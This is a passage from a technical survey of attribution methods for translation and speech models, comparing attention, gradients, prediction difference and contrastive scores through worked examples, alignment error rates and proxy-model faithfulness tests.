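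$$z = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.46, \qquad p = \sigma(1.46) = 0.81$$

The sigmoid's slope at this point is $p(1-p) = 0.153$, so each word's gradient is 0.153 times its attention weight. With word 2's value set to zero, the sum is 0.26 and the probability is 0.56, so word 2's prediction difference is 0.247.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
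| Gradient norm | 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Gradient times input | 0.009 | 0.184 | 0.031 |
| Prediction difference | 0.009 | 0.247 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.013 | 0.256 | 0.043 |

Attention and the gradient norm rank word 1 first, while the other three scores rank word 2 first and word 1 last. In this model, the attention weight and the gradient both measure how strongly the output responds to a change at a position, and it responds twice as strongly to a change in word 1 as to the same change in word 2. The other scores measure how much the actual value contributed, and word 1 contributed almost nothing because its value is close to zero. Word 2 is therefore the better explanation of where this prediction came from, but a change of a given size would matter most at word 1. Replacing word 1's value with 4 would raise the probability to 0.98.

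This reversal also happens in a purely linear model, so the curve of the sigmoid does not cause it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that grow to a total of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ in ten years. An extra dollar earns far more in $x_2$. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ accounts for 105,000 dollars of the total and $x_2$ for only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a local attribution and a contribution measured from a baseline a global one. They prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and prediction difference with a zero baseline all agree if the model is linear. The gradient norm can still rank the inputs differently, as it does in the investment example.

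These scores keep the attention weights fixed, as value zeroing does. Deleting word 1 instead, so that softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining words, raises the probability to 0.97 and changes word 1's score from 0.009 to −0.16. Two versions of prediction difference can therefore give the same word different scores, each correct for the change it measures.

### When either word is enough

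Redundant words cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose a model has two source words, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is missing. Each has an attention weight of 0.5, and the model computes

$$z = 8 \cdot \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2) - 4, \qquad p = \sigma(z)$$

With both words present, the probability is 0.98. Removing one leaves $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so the probability doesn't change and each word has a prediction difference of zero. Their gradients are also zero, because the sum is well above the cap of 1 and a small change has no effect. But removing both words lowers the probability to 0.02.

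Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this shape to criticise both gradients and single removals. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from zero and adding up the slopes before the sum reaches the cap, which gives each word 0.48. Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and divides up the differences, and would also give each word 0.48.

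Gradient norm, gradient times input and prediction difference agree perfectly in this example, but someone who took their agreement as confirmation would wrongly conclude that the model used neither word. The attention weights of 0.5 don't show that the model used the words either. Softmax weights always add up to one, so two irrelevant words could have had the same weights.

Integrated gradients also has a blind spot. A model that requires both words could use $z = 8 \cdot \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 4$. The probability is again 0.98 with both words and 0.02 with neither, but now it is also 0.02 with only one.

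| Score of each word | Either word is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.14 |
| Prediction difference | 0 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases, although a translator who wanted to shorten the source sentence would need to know which case applied. Prediction difference clearly distinguishes the two cases, but its zeros don't show that the two words matter together.

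Ancona and colleagues formalize this trade-off as a property called sensitivity-*n*. A method satisfies it if the scores in every group of *n* inputs add up to the change in the output when that group is removed. Prediction difference satisfies it for single inputs, and integrated gradients satisfies it for all inputs together. None of the methods they study satisfies it for every group size unless the model behaves linearly, because one score per input cannot capture how inputs interact.

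An experiment on a picture of a handwritten zero illustrates the consequence. Blanking out pixels in the order given by prediction difference changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients had caused the larger change. Which method ranks inputs better can therefore depend on how many are removed.

### Disagreement in trained classifiers

Trained networks show the same kinds of disagreement, and complex networks show more of it. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five other methods on five text classification datasets. The methods included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions for many randomly masked versions of the input. Kendall's rank correlation averaged 0.27 among the five methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention. Among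 the five methods alone, the average was 0.43 for a recurrent model but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small Transformer. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent model and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. For a recurrent news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. Two methods can score zero on this measure if they choose the same words in different orders. Gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words in any order. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random sets of 11 words would share about 25%.

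In data on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues also found that plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. The pairs match Ancona and colleagues' distinction between local and global attribution, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from what the methods measure rather than from faulty estimates.

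Some researchers had treated low agreement as evidence that a method was unfaithful. Jain and Wallace, for example, relied partly on low agreement in their case against attention. Neely and colleagues reject this kind of test. They argue that several rankings can summarise a complicated model equally faithfully, and that a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. They recommend testing each method against the model instead.

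Neely and colleagues' argument holds for methods that measure different things, but not for two methods that estimate the same quantity. Gradient times input estimates the prediction difference when a word's embedding is replaced with a zero vector, so if the two rank the words differently, the estimate has failed. Similarly, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their average correlation in Neely and colleagues' results was only 0.28. Neely and colleagues conclude that the two are not interchangeable. But if both estimate the same Shapley values, at least one must also often be far off.

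A single method can also give different scores for two models trained in the same way. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained a speech model nine times for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. The models were at least 99% accurate and nearly always gave the same answers. But the top 20% of scores from pairs of models usually overlapped by less than 60%, and for LIME the overlap was often barely better than chance. Agreement was much higher when Shen and colleagues removed whole words from spoken commands, where a few words decide the answer. They regard low agreement as a sign that the methods are unreliable. The scores could also differ because the models do, since a speaker's voice is present throughout a recording and two equally accurate models may use different parts of it.

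### Attention and removal in speech models

Speech systems are a closer comparison to translation because they also write their output one token at a time. Papi and colleagues tested three models on recordings from the European Parliament. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, only transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million parameters, transcribe and translate English and Italian. For each output token, Papi and colleagues compared the cross-attention weights with a map from the removal method SPES.

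Attention has one weight per time step, while a SPES map has separate scores for different frequencies within each step. To make them comparable, Papi and colleagues kept only the highest SPES score in each time step. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when they have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

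Averaged over all layers and heads, the attention weights had correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 with the input maps. English transcription was at the top of this range, and translation was between 0.49 and 0.55. In every model, the lowest two decoder layers had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.21, so their attention is nearly useless for approximating the input maps. In the largest model, the correlations stayed below 0.33 through the fifth of its 12 layers. Averaging heads helped more than choosing one. In the top layer of the smallest model, single heads had correlations of 0.32 to 0.52, but averaging their weights raised the correlation to 0.59.

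A correlation of 0.5 does not support Papi and colleagues' summary that cross-attention captures "only about 50% of input relevance". The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, which here is about 24% to 40%. That share describes variation between scores, not how much of the model's evidence attention captures. For example, the scores (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.8, 0.8, 0) have a correlation of 0.53, although both rank the same position first. Part of the reported correlation may also arise because both maps move forward through the recording as the text does.

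The encoder mixes information between time steps, so Papi and colleagues also applied the removal procedure to the encoder's output vectors, which attention draws on. The correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75, an increase they attribute to context mixing. This is reasonable, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the encoder maps, unlike the input maps, did not have to be reduced to one score per time step. In a preliminary test on the smallest model, averaging the SPES scores instead of taking the highest lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.46, a change as large as many of the increases they attribute to mixing.

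They also removed the parts of the recordings that each method ranked highest and measured the damage to the smallest model's transcripts, with a higher score indicating a better explanation. Attention scored 41.2, SPES maps reduced to time steps scored 52.9, and full SPES maps scored 91.3. Most of the gap between attention and the full maps therefore comes from the missing frequency information, which attention weights cannot provide. The comparison also favours SPES somewhat, because SPES chooses its regions by a similar kind of removal.

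Producing the output and its attention weights for a whole test set took between 2.5 and 6.5 minutes on one graphics processor, while the SPES maps took about 27 hours for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest. Attention averaged over the upper layers may be good enough for tasks such as working out when each word was spoken, but Papi and colleagues advise against using attention as the only explanation of a model's output.

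### Why this word and not that one

Even a single method can rank the same words differently when it explains a prediction by comparison with a specific alternative. A contrastive explanation shows why a model chose one word, the target, over another, the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows. "Dog" becomes important when the foil is "crying", and "stop" becomes important when the foil is "walking".

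Yin and Neubig compute such scores by taking the gradient of the target's output minus the foil's, or by subtracting a removal's effect on the foil from its effect on the target. They tested these scores on pairs of sentences with one grammatical and one ungrammatical ending, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked the word that decides the grammar, here "teenagers", higher than ordinary scores did. The improvement was usually larger when that word was further from the prediction. But this test mostly measures plausibility. "Many" also shows that the subject is plural, so a map that highlighted it might describe the model correctly.

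Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, extended contrastive explanations to speech translation and found that subtracting probabilities often fails. Write $P$ for the probabilities with the full input and $\tilde{P}$ for those after a removal, with $t$ for the target and $f$ for the foil. The usual difference score is

$$\big(P(t) - \tilde{P}(t)\big) - \big(P(f) - \tilde{P}(f)\big)$$

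If the foil's probability is tiny throughout, this is almost the same as the ordinary score for the target. Conti and colleagues use a relative score instead:

$$\frac{P(t)}{P(t) + P(f)} - \frac{\tilde{P}(t)}{\tilde{P}(t) + \tilde{P}(f)}$$

To see the difference in the running example, suppose a model has produced "She has" and gives "written" a probability of 0.90 and "wrote" 0.01. The table gives invented probabilities for two removals.

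| Removed word | "written" | "wrote" | Prediction difference | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *geschrieben* | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "has" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.74 |

Ordinary prediction difference ranks *geschrieben* first, with a score of 0.80, because the model can hardly predict the verb without it. Its relative score is zero because removing it divides the probabilities of both "written" and "wrote" by ten, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

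The weakness comes from subtracting probabilities. The fraction $P(t)/(P(t)+P(f))$ equals $\sigma(z_t - z_f)$, where $z_t$ and $z_f$ are the raw scores before softmax. For single removals and one-token words, applying Yin and Neubig's subtraction to raw scores would therefore rank the context words exactly as the relative score does.

Conti and colleagues tested the scores on English speakers talking about themselves. "I was curious" doesn't mark the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation needs either the feminine *curiosa* or the masculine *curioso*, and the speaker's voice may influence the choice. They adapted SPES to explain this choice in translations into French, Spanish and Italian. For French, maps from the difference score correlated at 0.93 with ordinary maps, compared with 0.33 for maps from the relative score.

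They then blanked out the highest-scoring parts of each recording. When they removed the top 2% by difference score, the French model produced one of the two forms of the word in under 20% of cases, so those parts mattered for the word as a whole. When they removed the top 20% by relative score, it still produced one of the forms in more than 30% of cases. Among the cases where the model still produced one of the forms, removing the top 5% changed over 70% of feminine forms to masculine. Masculine forms changed to feminine only about 30% of the time, even when more of the recording was removed.

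Conti and colleagues suggest that the model uses the masculine by default, without any particular cue in the voice. This would explain why removing cues seldom produces feminine forms. It also makes the 70% harder to interpret, because blanking out almost any part of the voice might push such a model towards the masculine.

In a follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), Conti, Fucci and colleagues found support for the idea of a default. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, leaving the decoder only its prefix. In the model with the best gender accuracy, the decoder then favored the masculine form by an average of 74% to 81%, depending on the language. It also favored the masculine form, though less strongly, for words that the full model had made feminine.

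In the same model's maps, "I" was the highest-scoring source word in 36% to 46% of the cases where blanking out the top regions changed the gender. The word has no gender in English, but it links the adjective to the speaker, whose voice can be heard in it. The highest scores fell in a band of frequencies above the pitch range that also helps listeners tell vowels apart, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that models would rely on pitch. However, nearly every removal that changed the gender also included some of the pitch range.

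## Comparison with human word alignments

Translation has reference answers that most explanation problems lack. People who know both languages can mark which source word each output word translates, and researchers can then check whether an attribution map scores that word highest. Many early comparisons of explanation methods for translation used this test. It measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but its results still need explaining, because the same method did well in one study and very badly in another.

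### From a map to an error rate

*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) defines word alignment as identifying which words in a source sentence correspond to which words in its translation. One word can correspond to several. For example, the German *übermorgen* corresponds to "the day after tomorrow".

An attribution map contains scores, which researchers have to convert into links. The usual rule links each output word to the source word with the highest score, so a map that gives *Brief* 0.51 and *den* 0.49 produces the same link as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Zouhar and Pylypenko also tried rules that keep every link whose score is above a fixed threshold or within some fraction of the best score.

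Models that split words into fragments need a further rule to turn links between fragments into links between words. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) link two words if any fragment of one is linked to any fragment of the other. Their system splits "cherry-pick" into six fragments, so this one word can get six different links.

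Annotators often divide their links into sure ones and possible ones, which are sensible but less clear-cut. Let $S$ be the sure links, $P$ the sure and possible links together, and $A$ the links from the method. The alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Papers usually multiply it by 100. Suppose a model translates *Er geht nach Hause* as "He is going home", and the annotators and the method choose these links:

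| Output word | Sure link | Possible link | Method's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | *Er* | | *Er* |
| is | | *geht* | *Er* |
| going | *geht* | | *geht* |
| home | *Hause* | *nach* | *nach* |

Two of the method's four links are sure, and three are either sure or possible. The human alignment has three sure links, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.286, or 28.6. Linking "is" to *geht* instead would lower the AER to 14.3, and also linking "home" to *Hause* instead would lower it to zero.

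Even an ideal map can't always reach an AER of zero. If a model translates "the day after tomorrow" as *übermorgen* and the annotators mark four sure links, a method that picks one source word gets an AER of at best 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Researchers therefore often train a second model in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links. This usually lowers the AER, but the merged links come from two models, so they don't explain either model's predictions.

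### Attention that is off by a word

Researchers often compare neural models with two older programs, fast-align and GIZA++. Both use large collections of translated sentences, without human alignments, to learn which words tend to correspond. They have an advantage over attention weights because they have access to the whole translation before they link any words.

Ding and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Koehn and Knowles, who compared the attention weights of six recurrent translation systems with links from fast-align. In five of the systems, the source word with the largest weight matched fast-align's choice for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words. In the German-English system the figure was 14.9%, and in an example they printed, every link appeared to be off by one position. Koehn and Knowles had no explanation for this. The system translated well, so a model can evidently work even when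 its attention weights are misleading as word alignments.

### Prediction difference against attention

In the 2019 study that adapted prediction difference to translation, Li, Li and colleagues measured the AER of every decoder layer in Transformers with one to six layers, adding up the weights of all the heads in each layer. For the six-layer models, the results were:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
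|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | 73.3 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| German-English | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |

They also tried a crude baseline that uses no translation model and links each output word to the source word most strongly associated with it statistically in the training data. The baseline scored 65.7 for Chinese-English and 53.0 for German-English, where even the best attention layer did slightly worse. Prediction difference scored 41.8 and 42.8, and fast-align scored 36.6 and 26.6.

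Li, Li and colleagues investigated why a good translation model gave worse alignments than an old statistical program. They suspected that the cause was words the model predicts mainly from the prefix. To find these words, they computed prediction difference for both source and prefix words. They classed each output word as source-driven or prefix-driven according to where the word with the highest score was. About 70% of output words were source-driven.

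In German-English, prediction difference had an AER of 33.9 on the source-driven words and 65.2 on the prefix-driven ones. Part of this gap comes from the words themselves, since fast-align also did worse on the prefix-driven words (38.5 against 22.6). The split also depends on the method being tested. If no source word has much effect on a prediction, the top source score is likely to be small and unreliable, so poor alignment is to be expected on the prefix-driven words.

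One of their examples is the Chinese sentence for "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". Chinese has no article here, so the annotators did not link "a" to any word. Prediction difference linked "a" to the word for "navigator" when only source words were allowed, and to the prefix word "is" when prefix words were allowed too. The second link is a more sensible explanation of the prediction, but a source-only alignment cannot include it.

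Prediction difference did much better on the model's own translations. Li, Li and colleagues aligned 200 of them by hand and measured an AER of 20.4 for prediction difference and 25.2 for fast-align. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the output sentences differ. But in both language pairs, the AER on human translations was also generally lower for words to which the model gave a higher probability. A human translation can contain words the model would never have produced, and it is unclear what a good explanation of such a word should look like.

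Li, Li and colleagues also compared alignment errors with translation errors. When the German-English model was given the preceding words of the human translation, its top-ranked next word differed from the human translator's in 23.6% of cases where prediction difference gave the right link and 35.6% where it gave a wrong one. They take this as a sign that wrong alignments lead to wrong translations, but an unusual or difficult word could also cause both. If the model did fail because it relied on the wrong source word, a faithful map has to highlight that word, and AER would count this as an error.

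### Gradients with and without smoothing

Ding and colleagues tested gradients on convolutional, recurrent and Transformer models with three language pairs. They compared gradient times input against attention and the gradient norm, each with and without added noise. Averaging the attention weights over noisy inputs raised the AER more often than it lowered it, so noise alone doesn't improve alignments.

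For German-English, smoothed gradient times input scored 27.3 on the convolutional model, 31.4 on the recurrent model and 36.4 on the Transformer (lower is better). Attention scored 38.5, 42.8 and 53.4. On the convolutional model, the smoothed gradients were slightly better than fast-align (28.4). Their lead was larger over a version of fast-align trained without the test sentences, at 8.7 points on merged Romanian-English links. GIZA++ was still better on German-English, at 21.0.

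Ding and colleagues also ran the test on the models' own translations, using automatic alignments as the reference because human ones would have cost too much. The AER of smoothed gradient times input on the Transformer fell from 36.4 to 26.6. They suggest that a model's behaviour is less noisy when the word being explained is one it is confident about, and that its translations are more literal and so easier to align.

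A year later, Li and colleagues published results in which gradient times input came last by a wide margin. The table below combines their results for Transformers with those of Ding and colleagues. The training data come from IWSLT and WMT, and the WMT sets are much larger.

| Method | Chinese-English, IWSLT | Chinese-English, WMT | German-English, WMT | German-English, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
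| Prediction difference | 50.6 | 32.7 | 34.1 | |
| Attention | 55.0 | 42.1 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| Gradient norm | 52.9 | 49.3 | 48.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient times input | 79.2 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient norm, smoothed | | | | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | | | | 36.4 |

Li and colleagues used the plain gradient, and their 73.5 is close to the 77.7 that Ding and colleagues got without smoothing on the same German-English test sentences. Smoothing improved Ding and colleagues' result by about 41 points, which is more than enough to explain the difference between their good result and the 73.5.

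Other explanations fit less well. Both studies treat negative evidence in the same way, because they take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, keep its sign and choose the largest value. A difference in how they combined word fragments would probably have changed the attention and gradient norm scores too, and those differ by only 3 to 5 points between the studies.

Even without smoothing, gradient times input isn't always poor. It scored 33.1 on Ding and colleagues' convolutional model, better than attention. Its failure seems to come from the noisy gradients of Transformers, which can flip the sign of a score. Its last place in Li and colleagues' proxy-model test therefore also applies only to the unsmoothed version.

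Smoothing also removes most of prediction difference's advantage over gradients. Chen and colleagues report both methods for six translation directions between English and German, French or Romanian. Smoothed gradient times input had the lower AER in four of them, and prediction difference had the lower AER by a point or less in the other two. The comparison slightly favours the gradients, since Ding and colleagues had tuned the noise level on some of the test sentences.

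Attention and the gradient norm are harder to rank. The gradient norm leads by 2.1 points on the smaller Chinese-English dataset and by 0.6 on German-English, while attention leads by 7.2 on the larger Chinese-English dataset. Li and colleagues point out that their proxy-model test, unlike AER, ranks the methods in the same order on all three datasets.

### Reading the weights one step later

The attention scores in these studies depend heavily on which layer the researchers read and when. Ding and colleagues' 53.4 for German-English comes from the last layer. Chen and colleagues trained Transformers with the same configuration and got 33.3 from the second-to-last layer. That is better than smoothed gradient times input, as was the case in five of the six directions. But earlier researchers had picked this layer by its AER on test data, so the comparison favours attention.

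Reading the weights one step late lowered the AER further, to 20.9. After merging the alignments from both directions, Chen and colleagues got 17.9 for German-English, compared with 17.8 for GIZA++. For Romanian-English, they beat GIZA++ by 2.1 points. On Chinese-English, which has much less word-for-word correspondence, reading the weights one step late still lowered the AER from 36.9 to 28.1.

The delay helps only in the right layer. Averaged over all layers, the German-English AER worsened from 40.9 at the usual step to 54.7 one step later, because the upper layers' weights by then correspond to the next output word. Layers also change roles during training. Chen and colleagues found that the fourth layer first aligned the latest prefix word with the source and later aligned the upcoming word instead.

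Earlier researchers had concluded that attention in Transformers captures word alignment poorly. Chen and colleagues showed that the attention weights do contain alignment information, but often at the following decoding step. The same effect might explain the shifted attention map that Koehn and Knowles saw, although they used a recurrent model.

When the weights are read might also explain part of a disagreement over the top layers. Li, Li and colleagues measured an AER of 94.0 in the last layer of their German-English model, compared with Ding and colleagues' 53.4. Chen and colleagues' delayed readings resemble Li, Li and colleagues' results, with the best scores in the middle layers and scores above 80 in the top two. But if Li, Li and colleagues also read the weights late, their best layer should have scored much better than 54.0, so something else must differ as well.

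Chen and colleagues used the delayed links to insert dictionary translations into the output at the right moment. This raised German-English BLEU from 32.3 to 34.3, compared with 33.7 for links from ordinary attention. The delayed weights are useful for this purpose even though they played no part in choosing the output words.

### Better links without a better explanation

Zenkel and colleagues lowered AER from 66.5 to 31.5 without changing the translation model, a German-English Transformer. The first score came from averaging all the model's attention weights. They then added a separate alignment layer on top of the decoder and trained it to predict the next word using only a weighted average of source vectors. The new layer's weights gave the second score.

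That layer still computed its weights without access to the output word, so they took the word as given and adjusted the weights in three small steps to make it more probable. This lowered the AER to 26.6. The links became much more accurate as alignments, but they do not explain the decoder's output any better, because the original decoder does not use the new layer and produces the same translations as before.

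The more recent *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) uses only the encoder of NLLB, a multilingual translation model. It encodes a sentence and its translation separately, then links words whose vectors are similar. This involves no prediction, so the links can't explain one. For English-German, the method had an AER of 17.7, or 11.8 when stopwords, which carry little meaning, were left out.

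AER also ignores output words that annotators linked to no source word, which made up 4.7% to 9.2% of output words in the three test sets that Li and colleagues used. For example, one English sentence says that airfields were crowded "as a result of many flight delays", but the Chinese original has no words for "as a result of". A user might well want to know why a model added a causal claim, but AER doesn't evaluate explanations for these words.

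Even when annotators provide a link, it may be reasonable for the model to use another word, as with *hat* and "She". In the worked example, the method lost points for linking "is" to *Er*, although *Er* rules out "are".

A very high AER is still a bad sign about a method. Most content words in Moradi and colleagues' recurrent model depended on particular source positions, and these are usually the ones a translator would expect, so a method that seldom connects "letter" with *Brief* is probably wrong about the model. The AER of 77.7 for plain gradient times input is therefore strong evidence against using it on Transformers. A difference of two or three points between better methods means very little, especially since prediction difference scored 34.1, 38.1 and 42.8 on German-English Transformers in three studies.

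Ding and colleagues reached a similar view of their own test, because they couldn't tell whether an alignment error came from the translation model, the explanation method or real ambiguity about which words correspond. They suggest evaluating gradient methods on simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

### Alignments in large language models

Large language models have no cross-attention, because the source sentence is part of the prompt, but some of their self-attention heads function similarly. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that every model they studied had heads that map source tokens to their translations. These heads made up a small fraction of the total and were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

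This is better evidence of faithfulness than a low AER because it tests what the model depends on. However, it applies to the heads as a group. A head could be essential for translation even if its most heavily weighted source word did not determine every output word.

Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, used such heads for live speech translation, where a system must decide whether it has enough input to output the next word. Their system holds a word back if the attention for that word peaks on a part of the source that isn't yet available. For each language pair, they chose eight heads of the language model Gemma-4 by how often each head's top source token matched word links produced by GPT-5-mini. With a delay of about two seconds, the system scored 28.8 BLEU for English-German, compared with 22.4 for the organisers' baseline. The two systems differ in other ways, so not all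 of the gain comes from the attention heads.

Even with these selected heads, about 81% of the attention weight fell on parts of the prompt other than the source sentence and the newly drafted words. Some of that weight may reflect real dependence on the rest of the prompt. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes "indicator heads" that focus on words such as "English" in the instruction, or on the colon before the translation, as well as "source heads" that focus on the source sentence. Every word of the output depends on the instruction to translate into English, but annotators link only the source sentence and its translation, so their alignments cannot include the instruction.

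## Training a second model on the selected words

Li and colleagues wanted a test that needs no annotators and covers the output words that human alignments leave unlinked. They train a second neural network, called a proxy model, to predict the translation model's next word from only the few words an explanation method ranks highest. If the proxy predicts well, they count the explanation as faithful.

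### Two words in, one word out

Let $f(c_t)$ be the word that the translation model ranks first in context $c_t$. An explanation method $\phi$ scores every context word for its relevance to $f(c_t)$, and the $k$ highest-scoring source words and $k$ highest-scoring prefix words form the set $W_t$. A proxy $Q$ with parameters $\theta$ receives this set and nothing else. The method's score is

$$\text{score}(\phi) = \min_{Q,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q_\theta(f(c_t) \mid W_t)\big]$$

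and lower is better. Taking the minimum over $Q$ means that each method is judged by the best proxy anyone could build from its words. Nobody can search all possible networks, or average over all possible sentences, so Li and colleagues approximate the score:

1. Run the translation model over the training sentences, with the prefix from the human translation, and record its top-ranked word at each step.
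2. Score the context words for that output word and keep the top $k$ from each side.
3. Train three proxies on the resulting examples.
4. Compute each proxy's perplexity on held-out sentences and report the lowest.

The first proxy is a three-layer feedforward network that takes the selected words as an unordered bag. The second passes them through a bidirectional LSTM and takes an attention-weighted sum of the outputs, and the third uses self-attention. Each explanation method has its own trained proxies.

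Suppose the model has produced "She has" and is about to produce "written", with $k = 1$. In the earlier invented example, prediction difference gave *geschrieben* 0.81 and "has" 0.70. If those are the top scores on each side, the proxy has to predict "written" from these two words. Suppose attention also picks *geschrieben* but prefers "She" in the prefix. The proxy's input then lacks the auxiliary verb, so it must allow for "wrote". If the proxy gives "written" a probability of 0.60 with the words from prediction difference and 0.30 with those from attention, this word adds $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$ to the total for prediction difference and $-\ln 0.30 = 1.20$ to the total for attention. A test set made up entirely of such words would give perplexities of 1.7 for prediction difference and 3.3 for attention.

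### The same ranking on six tasks

Li and colleagues translated German, Chinese and French into English. The three smaller datasets, from IWSLT, have 167,000 to 237,000 sentence pairs, and the three larger ones, from WMT, have 4.5 million to 40.8 million. On the smaller datasets they explained a Transformer with two layers and four attention heads, and a recurrent model with one layer. On the larger ones they used only a Transformer, in the standard "base" size but with four heads. The table gives perplexities for $k = 1$. The two German-English IWSLT rows show the best result among the three proxies, and the other rows use the self-attention proxy.

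| Task and model | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English, IWSLT, Transformer | 5.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 119.5 |
| Chinese-English, IWSLT, Transformer | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| French-English, IWSLT, Transformer | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| German-English, IWSLT, recurrent | 6.5 | 7.8 | | 154.9 |
| Chinese-English, IWSLT, recurrent | 11.3 | 13.2 | | 243.1 |
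| French-English, IWSLT, recurrent | 5.5 | 6.7 | | 194.9 |
| German-English, WMT, Transformer | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| Chinese-English, WMT, Transformer | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| French-English, WMT, Transformer | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

A perplexity of 5.5 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 0.18 for the model's choice. In the first row, the corresponding probabilities are 0.09 for gradient norm, 0.07 for attention and 0.008 for gradient times input. Two words chosen by prediction difference leave considerable uncertainty, but much less than two words chosen by the other methods. Prediction difference outperforms gradient norm by a large margin on Transformers and a fairly small one on recurrent models.

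Gradient times input also does far worse than the other methods on the recurrent models, so the noisy gradients of Transformers cannot fully explain its failure.

The four methods ranked in the same order for every $k$ that Li and colleagues tried on the German-English IWSLT Transformer. Perplexity fell for all four as $k$ grew, but for the best three it fell only slightly beyond $k = 2$. Computing scores for tens of millions of sentences would have taken too much computing time, so they trained the WMT proxies on a sample of one million. They first checked on Chinese-English that doubling the sample made little difference and did not change the ranking.

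They also tested the trained proxies on other kinds of prediction. When the translation model worked from its own prefix, as it does in normal use, perplexity was 4.7 for prediction difference and 11.5 for attention. Both are slightly better than under teacher forcing, perhaps because the model produces more common words when it works from its own prefix. When the proxies predicted the human translator's word instead, the figures rose to 23.3 and 57.1, because the proxies had learned to copy the model and a human translation contains words the model would not have produced. The four methods ranked in the same order throughout.

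Finally, they drew a thousand random test sets from the Chinese-English IWSLT data at each of several sizes. The self-attention proxy reproduced the original ranking in 99.8% of the smallest sets, which had 1% of the data, and in all the larger ones. This shows that the test set was large enough, but the resampling reused the same proxies and translation model, so new proxies or a translation model trained from another random start might still give a different order.

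Attention's third place is less certain than prediction difference's first. The paper defines attention scores for a single layer and head but does not say how it combined the layers and heads in its actual models, a choice that changed alignment error rates enormously in other studies. On French-English, attention's perplexity rose from 12.1 with the two-layer Transformer to 41.1 with the larger one, while prediction difference's hardly changed. An ill-suited layer could explain the rise, but so could other things. The test also uses a prefix word selected by each method, and for attention this selection relies on the decoder's self-attention. A poorly chosen prefix word raises the perplexity even if the weights on the source are excellent.

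### Fewer rules, used more often

Li and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the success of prediction difference. They treat each training example as a rule, such as "*geschrieben* and 'has' give 'written'", and count how often each rule recurs in the German-English IWSLT data:

| Method | Different rules | Rules that occur once | Rules that occur more than 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
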